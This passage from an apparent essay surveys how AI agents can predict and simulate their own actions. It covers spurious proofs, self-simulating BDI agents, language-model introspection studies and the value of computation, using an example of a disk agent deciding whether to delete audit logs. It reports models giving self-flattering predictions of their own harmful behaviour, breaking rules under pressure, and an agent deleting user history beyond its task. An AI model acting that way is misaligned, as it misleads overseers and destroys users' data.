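Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and, because 5 is more than 0, takes the 5.
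2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is trivially true.
3. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
5. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent turns down the 10 because it has proved that taking it would yield 0, and that statement is true only because the agent turns down the 10. Thinking for longer does not help, because the agent finds the proof by searching for a long time.

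A similar problem affects agents that use probabilities. The probability of a failed audit given deletion is P(failure and deletion) / P(deletion). If the agent is certain it will not delete the logs, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant use this mistake to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how an agent should evaluate an action it will not take. They are not mainly worried that real machines will make it. A milder version of the mistake seems more likely in practice, in which an agent wrongly expects an action to end in disaster, so it never takes the action and never sees the evidence that would correct the belief.

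### Attempts at a repair

The agent could treat its own action as an outside intervention, as the do-operator does. It sets the action to "take the 10" and calculates that it would get 10. The disk agent's calculations have all worked this way. Demski and Garrabrant object that whoever sets up such a problem has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, but an agent inside the world cannot observe where that division lies.

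The division matters when the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose two copies of the disk agent manage two servers that hold the same logs, and the audit needs only one set. If each copy changes only its own action in the model and assumes that the other will keep its logs, deletion looks safe. But both copies run the same program, so both delete their logs and leave none for the audit.

Another idea is to leave the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. This avoids dividing by zero but can produce absurd forecasts. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably also do harmful things, so the agent concludes that going right is dangerous and therefore goes left.

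The agent can also follow a rule of taking any action it proves it will not take. As long as its logic proves only true statements, it can then never prove that it will not take the 10, so it cannot dismiss that option on those grounds. An agent that uses probabilities can get a similar effect by occasionally taking each action at unpredictable moments and learning from the results.

However, an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might excuse it, so stealing once as an experiment could make stealing look profitable. An agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job. Experiments also have drawbacks, such as ruined audits.

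Finally, the agent could model itself as a separate agent, using the methods it uses to predict others. It could then imagine choosing differently without contradicting what it knows about itself. Similarly, a person who knows she will take the 10 can imagine taking the 5, even if she has to suppose she has gone blind to explain it. The objection is that this approach assumes the agent can view itself from outside, which is the ability that needed explaining. But an engineer can provide a rough version of that view by giving the agent a copy of its own program to run.

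### A clone that cannot look ahead

*Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) does this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Such an agent keeps track of its beliefs, goals and the plans it has committed to, and its developer gives it a library of plans with an order of preference. In the paper's main example, the agent crosses a grid by always moving to the free square nearest its destination. When it meets a wall, it can keep stepping right and then left without ever getting round.

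Their method works as follows:

1. Before acting, the agent places a clone of itself in a simulator. The clone runs the agent's real decision program, but what it perceives and does is simulated.
2. The simulation continues until the clone reaches the goal or meets a problem, such as a missed deadline, a forbidden state, or a return to a square it has already visited.
3. If there is a problem, the agent searches the other options in its plan library. It stops when it finds a state from which its usual preferences lead to the goal.

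The clone cannot run simulations itself, which ends the regress after one layer but also makes the clone a slightly worse decision-maker than the agent it represents. It may walk into a trap that the real agent would foresee on the way, so some forecasts will be too pessimistic.

Foreseeing a problem takes little computation because the simulation follows only the agent's preferred action at each step. Finding a way around the problem takes far more, since eight options at each of 25 steps give 8²⁵, or about 4 × 10²², possible sequences. Hübner and colleagues tried three searches, which look for a detour near the agent's current position, near the predicted problem, or in between. The table gives the number of simulated states each search visited, followed by the number of moves in the route it found.

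| Shape of the wall | Early detour | In between | Late detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 8,414; 15 moves | 6,415; 15 moves | 2,578; 19 moves |
| U-shaped | 3,489; 23 moves | 6,032; 23 moves | 6,890; 26 moves |
| H-shaped | 12,353; 25 moves | 11,372; 25 moves | 11,053; 28 moves |

The agent never got past the straight wall without a clone. With a clone but no search, it predicted the failure after ten simulated states and did not set out. Removing the options that led away from the goal cut the search at the H-shaped wall by about 35 percent. However, the comparison with 8²⁵ overstates the method's advantage, because Hübner and colleagues report that it visits about as many states as A*, a standard search algorithm that needs no model of the agent.

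Those tests used a perfect model of a grid that never changed. In further tests, walls appeared and disappeared at random. The clone then followed the most likely course of events, multiplied the probabilities of the steps, and stopped when the product fell below a required certainty. If each step is 99 percent certain, the horizon is 10 steps when the required certainty is 90 percent and 119 steps when it is 30 percent.

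With a requirement of 0.9 and a wall changing about once in ten moves, the agent crossed the grid in only 30 percent of runs. It spent too long searching, and the researchers counted any run that visited more than 13,000 states as a missed deadline. Another version used the clone to detect problems but chose its alternative at random. It always got across, though by a longer route. When walls changed in more than about four moves out of ten, its routes were about as short as those from the search. In this scenario, then, the quick forecast was often worth having even when the long search was not. The agent also perceives nothing while it searches, so it cannot react to anything during a ten-minute search.

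### Whether language models can predict themselves

An engineer can also clone a language-model agent, but the clone has to run the whole model at every simulated step. It would take much less computation to ask the model what it would do. Asking this question differs from self-simulation, in which the model predicts the results of its action.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can know more about its own behaviour than an outsider can learn. They trained models to answer questions about their own responses to a prompt, such as whether the response would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same kind of examples, and tested both on new tasks.

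Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent when predicting GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap. In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, none of them about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent.

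Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the trained models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a review is too long to work out this way. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time. An agent planning its next few hours needs to make these harder predictions about itself.

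Evidence from models without such training is mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested, among other things, whether models' judgements of grammar reflect the probabilities they assign to sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. But Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, on average over four tasks (p = 0.021). One task was to name the word at a given position in the model's own future answer.

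Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, which side of a moral dilemma it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. A planning agent needs to predict its own choices, but GPT-5.2's success may not come from special knowledge of itself. From a study of a smaller model, Naphade and colleagues conjecture that asking for a prediction makes a model consider the dilemma more broadly, so GPT-5.2 may simply have given a more careful answer.

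Blandfort and Pawar (2026) included controls for this kind of explanation in *Strangers to Themselves*. They ran nine behavioural tests on 12 model versions, measuring, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure or breaks a rule while acting as an agent. Each model also predicted its own rates under different conditions. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

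| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better predictor than any of these, at +0.53. Asking a model about itself mainly added a flattering bias. Given only a description, models rated their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. A prediction by the disk agent that it would not delete the archives is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

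These results are compatible with Binder and colleagues' because the two studies tested different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes a short answer to one prompt in a single pass through its network, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer. A tendency across many situations does not appear in any single pass.

When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, self-prediction improved for the trained behaviour. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described what they used to do. This mismatch may be avoidable, because the self-predictions of Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o partly kept up with its changed behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on fixed self-explanations came to describe their own changed behaviour better than the behaviour in their training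 examples.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tests in which models seemed to report on their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well. They accept that Binder and colleagues' models used information that outsiders lacked, but argue that a model can do this just by running its usual computation, without monitoring it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes modelling oneself from being aware of one's own processing. The dispute hardly matters for what-if simulation, because a planning agent needs a correct prediction regardless of how it produces one.

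### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

To explain a past decision, an agent may need a counterfactual about itself, such as what fact would have led it to choose differently. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models for such explanations. In one test, a model judged whether a house would sell for more than 1.5 million dollars, given its floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. It then had to change the description so that it would have given the other answer. The researchers had the models judge every possible combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse the answer.

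When the models were free to make any change, they usually made one that worked but was far too large. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46 percent of cases, which does little to explain why the house was cheap. When told to make the smallest change that worked, the models often changed too little. In a test about income, the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all three tests, this instruction raised the share of answers with the exact smallest change from 2.9 to 14.9 percent.

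In a separate test, o3 compared the sizes of changes perfectly, so poor arithmetic does not explain these failures. Across 50 rewordings of the income question, 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes failed every time, so inconsistency does not explain them either. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never explicitly considered what it would answer. Instructions to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

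Ordinary explanations contain more useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Other models predicted each model's judgement of the second case from its judgement of the first, with or without its explanation. The explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and a perfect score. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained information about the models' own decisions that other models did not have.

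But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Explanations can therefore help on average and still be a poor basis for assigning blame in a single case.

Training may improve such explanations. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour did substantially better than the untrained model.

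For now, the disk agent's owner would learn more about q by running a copy of the agent several times on a replica of the server with a full disk. If it deleted the archives in 10 of 20 trials, q would be about 0.5, and archiving would have an expected loss of 12.7, more than the 11.0 for waiting. The replica would have to closely resemble the real server. Blandfort and Pawar also tried predicting models' behaviour by watching them in invented scenarios based on descriptions of the tests, but behaviour in those scenarios had a correlation of only +0.14 with behaviour in the tests themselves.

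## When simulation is worth its cost

Running a copy of the agent twenty times on a replica server takes computing power, and the disk keeps filling in the meantime. If the agent simulates each candidate action separately, the cost of a decision is

candidates × rollouts per candidate × steps per rollout × cost per step

If a language model acts as the simulator and takes one second per step, running 1,000 rollouts of 20 steps for each of three candidate actions would take 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours, on one machine. Winfield's robot could test thirty actions in half a second because it ran one rollout per action on a fast physics simulator.

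The formula applies when the agent compares actions only at the first step and follows a fixed rule afterwards. If it also explores every choice at every later step, k actions over H steps give k^H sequences. Three actions over 20 steps give about 3.5 billion.

### Sampling a few futures

Chance makes the search larger still, because one action can lead to many different states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, describe a planner whose cost does not depend on how many states there are. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state:

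1. From the present state, the planner simulates each of the k actions C times.
2. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps.
3. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the C states it led to, with later rewards discounted. A state's value is that of its best action.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value at the top.

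The computation grows as (kC)^H, where k is the number of actions, C is the number of samples per action and H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With two actions, three samples and four steps, the planner reaches 1,296 states at the last step. A larger world doesn't require more computation, because a small sample can give a good estimate of an average even if it misses most possible outcomes.

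Guaranteeing a nearly optimal action requires far larger samples. Suppose no reward exceeds 1 and each step discounts later rewards by 10 percent, so the total cannot exceed 10. Coming within 1 of the best possible total requires, by the published formulas, 79 steps and about 55 billion samples of each action at every state, which is more than 10⁸⁰⁰ simulator calls. Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to its square root. They also suggest merging identical states, which helps a lot when the agent can reach only a few states.

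They also prove that no planner with only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every case. Their example is a tree with two choices at each step and a reward at the end of one randomly chosen path. Finding the reward takes on the order of 2^H simulator calls for a tree of H steps, or about a million for 20 steps. A disaster at the end of a single path would be just as hard to find.

### What a computation is worth

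An agent that cannot simulate everything has to choose which simulations to run. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this choice around 1990. It treats a computation as an action with a cost and a benefit:

value of a computation = expected loss if the agent acts now − expected loss if it computes first − cost of computing

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* uses a similar quantity to control how much a program reasons before it acts in a high-stakes medical domain.

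In the disk example, a perfect check on whether the audit needs the logs lowers the expected loss from 8.9 to 5.6, so it is worth at most 3.3. If running the check adds 4 to the loss, the agent should archive the logs without checking. The value of a check falls steeply as it becomes less reliable. In the table, a check is equally reliable whether or not the audit needs the logs.

| How often the check is right | Expected loss after checking | Most the check is worth |
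|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 8.9 | 0 |

Even an accurate simulation has no value if it cannot change the agent's decision. The last check provides information, but the agent would archive the logs whatever the result.

Two such checks are worth 0.6 together if their errors are independent, although the first alone is worth nothing. If both indicate that the audit does not need the logs, the probability of need falls to 0.02, which is low enough for the agent to delete them. If both indicate that the audit does need them, the agent should wait. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) makes this point about the common shortcut of judging each computation as if it were the last. An agent that uses this shortcut tends to stop computing too early, because it often takes more than one result to change a decision.

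Hay and colleagues also prove that if an agent chooses its computations optimally, their average number is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If each simulation costs 0.01 and can reveal only whether the audit needs the logs, the disk agent should run at most 330 simulations on average.

A single decision can take longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. If simulated successes and failures of the second option keep cancelling out, the two rates become equally likely again each time, and one more simulation is again worth running. The total computation can then outweigh the benefit of making a better choice. An agent with a deadline therefore needs a separate limit on its total computation.

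The theory also differs from bandit theory, in which a program avoids options that look bad because each trial has real consequences. Ruining an audit in a simulator does no real harm, so an agent can investigate actions that look dangerous.

### Imagining what the agent already believes

Checking on the audit gives the agent a new fact. If it only simulates the night using its existing estimate of 0.10, the expected loss from archiving is still 8.9. The simulation has no value for an agent that has already worked out everything its beliefs imply.

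Real agents have not always done so, and imagining the night might remind the disk agent of something it read earlier.

Chen and Chen partly separated these two benefits in their tests on the household game. In one of their notes, they included whether an action worked and how it changed the scene but left out the objects it revealed, to exclude anything the model could not have predicted. This note raised accuracy on single decisions by 7.2 percentage points for Llama 8B and by about 2.5 for the two larger models. The complete observation raised it by 11.0 and about 8 points, respectively, so most of the benefit for the larger models came from facts they could not have predicted.

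Self-simulation did help Qwen over whole games, and it also shortened the average game from 17.3 to 13.7 steps. But each note requires another call to the model. With four candidates at every step, writing and rating the notes takes about 110 calls per game, compared with 69 for rating the actions alone. Self-simulation therefore saves resources only if a step in the world uses more resources than several calls to the model.

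### Choosing when and how far to look ahead

Simulating a fixed number of steps ahead wastes computation on easy decisions and may not look far enough ahead for hard ones. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses how many steps to imagine before each action, from zero up to a limit of five in the household game. In the simpler version, the language model chooses this number based on the task and the current scene, reads the imagined steps, and then picks an action.

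In the other version, a small added network learns to choose the horizon, which is the number of steps to imagine. Liu and colleagues tried every horizon for each step in an expert's record and labeled the step with the one that made the expert's action most likely, after a penalty for each imagined step. The network learned from these labels, then from trial and error with a similar penalty.

They measured cost in tokens on a scale where 0 means no lookahead and 1 means always looking ahead five steps. These are the results without extra training on 140 household tasks:

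| Method | Success | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive horizon | 41.4% | 0.25 |
| RAP (tree search) | 28.6% | 0.42 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 25.0% | 0.39 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 16.3% | 0.58 |

Adaptive lookahead did better than tree search and used fewer tokens. However, most of its gain over a plain reactive agent did not require prediction. The reactive agent succeeded in 19.3 percent of tasks, while an agent that compared several actions without predicting anything, and used about as much computation as adaptive lookahead, succeeded in 36.4 percent.

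The trained version succeeded in 88.6 percent of tasks at a cost of 0.21. Without the final stage of trial-and-error training, it succeeded in only 71.4 percent, barely more than the 70.7 percent of an agent trained on the same expert records with no lookahead. The agent apparently had to learn how to use its forecasts before they helped. Even the fully trained version was slow, with a median decision time of 14.2 seconds, and forecasting typically took about 8 of those seconds.

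Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a model to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. When they removed its option to skip planning, it used 5,451 tokens per task instead of 4,925, and its accuracy fell from 66.6 to 65.2 percent. The option saved only about a tenth of the tokens because the model still planned on about 85 percent of turns. A model that imitated the original reasoning used only 3,844 tokens and was right 65.3 percent of the time, so at this stage structured planning used more tokens for a small gain in accuracy.

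The advantage was larger after further training. Deng and colleagues trained a smaller version of the planning model and an ordinary reasoning model from the same base for 400 steps of trial and error. The planning model then solved 56.2 percent of problems, compared with 47.6 percent for the ordinary model, and used 34 percent fewer tokens. Part of the difference may be because only the planning model was first trained on worked examples.

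An agent can also save computation by remembering outcomes instead of generating them. In *WebATLAS*, Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) sent simple agents to explore test websites and stored a summary of what each action did. When the main agent considers an action, it looks up the stored result and weighs whether it could recover from it. The agent completed 63.0 percent of 165 tasks, compared with 47.9 percent for the agent it extends, though a planning component contributed to the gain.

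The lookup replaces invented outcomes with observed ones, but explorers have to collect those observations safely. They can place orders on a test shop, but not on a real one. If no explorer has tried an action, the memory returns only a generic placeholder, so the agent gets no specific warning about it.

### The case for acting without a simulation

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued around 1990 that the world is its own best model. It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses its surroundings often enough does not need an internal copy of them. He built robots this way, using simple layers of behaviour that connected sensors almost directly to movement.

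The disk example supports part of Brooks's argument. If the agent can open the audit's settings and see which files the audit reads, that is nearly the perfect check worth 3.3, and it may take less than a second. Simulation could not reveal the same fact. But sensors show only the present, so an agent cannot observe the effect of deleting the logs until it has deleted them. Brooks's approach therefore works best when mistakes show up quickly and the agent can correct them.

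Reactive guardrails apply the same idea to safety by judging the action from the present state. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested such guardrails on 324 proposed actions from ordinary computer tasks with harmless instructions. The guardrails had to classify each action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9 percent correctly. It approved all 49 actions from ordinary runs, but was right on only half of the 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard.

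Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran an agent on 45 tasks with such hazards. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history. Deleting everything completes the task but destroys data the user wanted to keep.

| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
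| Stopped after repeated blocks | not applicable | 4.4% |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Judging single actions well therefore did little to improve the outcomes of whole tasks. The experiment did not include a predictive guardrail, so it is not evidence that one would have done better. The agent and the guardrail also ran on models from late 2025.

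An agent can test an action in a sandbox instead of predicting its result. The disk agent could copy the server, delete the logs there and run the audit immediately. This removes prediction errors about anything the copy includes, and it is worthwhile if the information justifies the resources the trial uses. It does not work for an email to a customer or a bank payment, because the sandbox contains neither the customer nor the bank.

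Making an action reversible reduces the need for a forecast. Suppose that when missing logs were the only problem, the owner could restore them and rerun the audit for a loss of 10 instead of 100. Deletion would then have an expected loss of 5.95 and be the best choice without a check. A perfect check would lower the loss only to 5.39, so its value would fall from 3.3 to less than 0.6. Spending on backups can therefore help more than spending on a better simulator.

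A person may know about a danger that is missing from both the model and the sandbox. But asking causes delay and takes the person's attention, so the agent should not ask about everything. The survey of text world models by Li and colleagues describes PAHF, a system that asks users to clarify ambiguous requests before it acts and learns from their corrections afterwards. When users' preferences changed, neither the clarifications nor the corrections were enough by themselves.

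| Kind of action | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Mistakes show at once and are easy to undo, as with a search | Act and observe |
| The danger is visible in the action or on the screen | Reactive guardrail |
| Harm comes later, and the agent can copy the system | Sandbox trial |
| Harm comes later, no copy is possible, and a tested model covers the case | Simulation |
| The action is irreversible, and the agent may lack an important fact | Ask a person |

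### Irreversible actions under time pressure

Simulation is more valuable when an action is irreversible, because the agent cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Under time pressure, the delay it causes does more harm. If each minute of delay adds 1 unit of loss for the disk agent, even a perfect check is not worth making if it takes longer than 3.3 minutes. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 284 metres in the median time Liu and colleagues' trained agent takes to make a decision.

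An agent that faces both problems at once has to do most of its reasoning beforehand. A shield can compute ahead of time which actions leave a way back to safety, and a trained network such as DreamGuard can check an action in milliseconds. Both work only if someone foresaw the type of situation. If no one did, the agent can look for a reversible action that gives it more time. The disk agent might pause the program filling the disk, if the program can resume without losing data, and then ask the owner about the logs.
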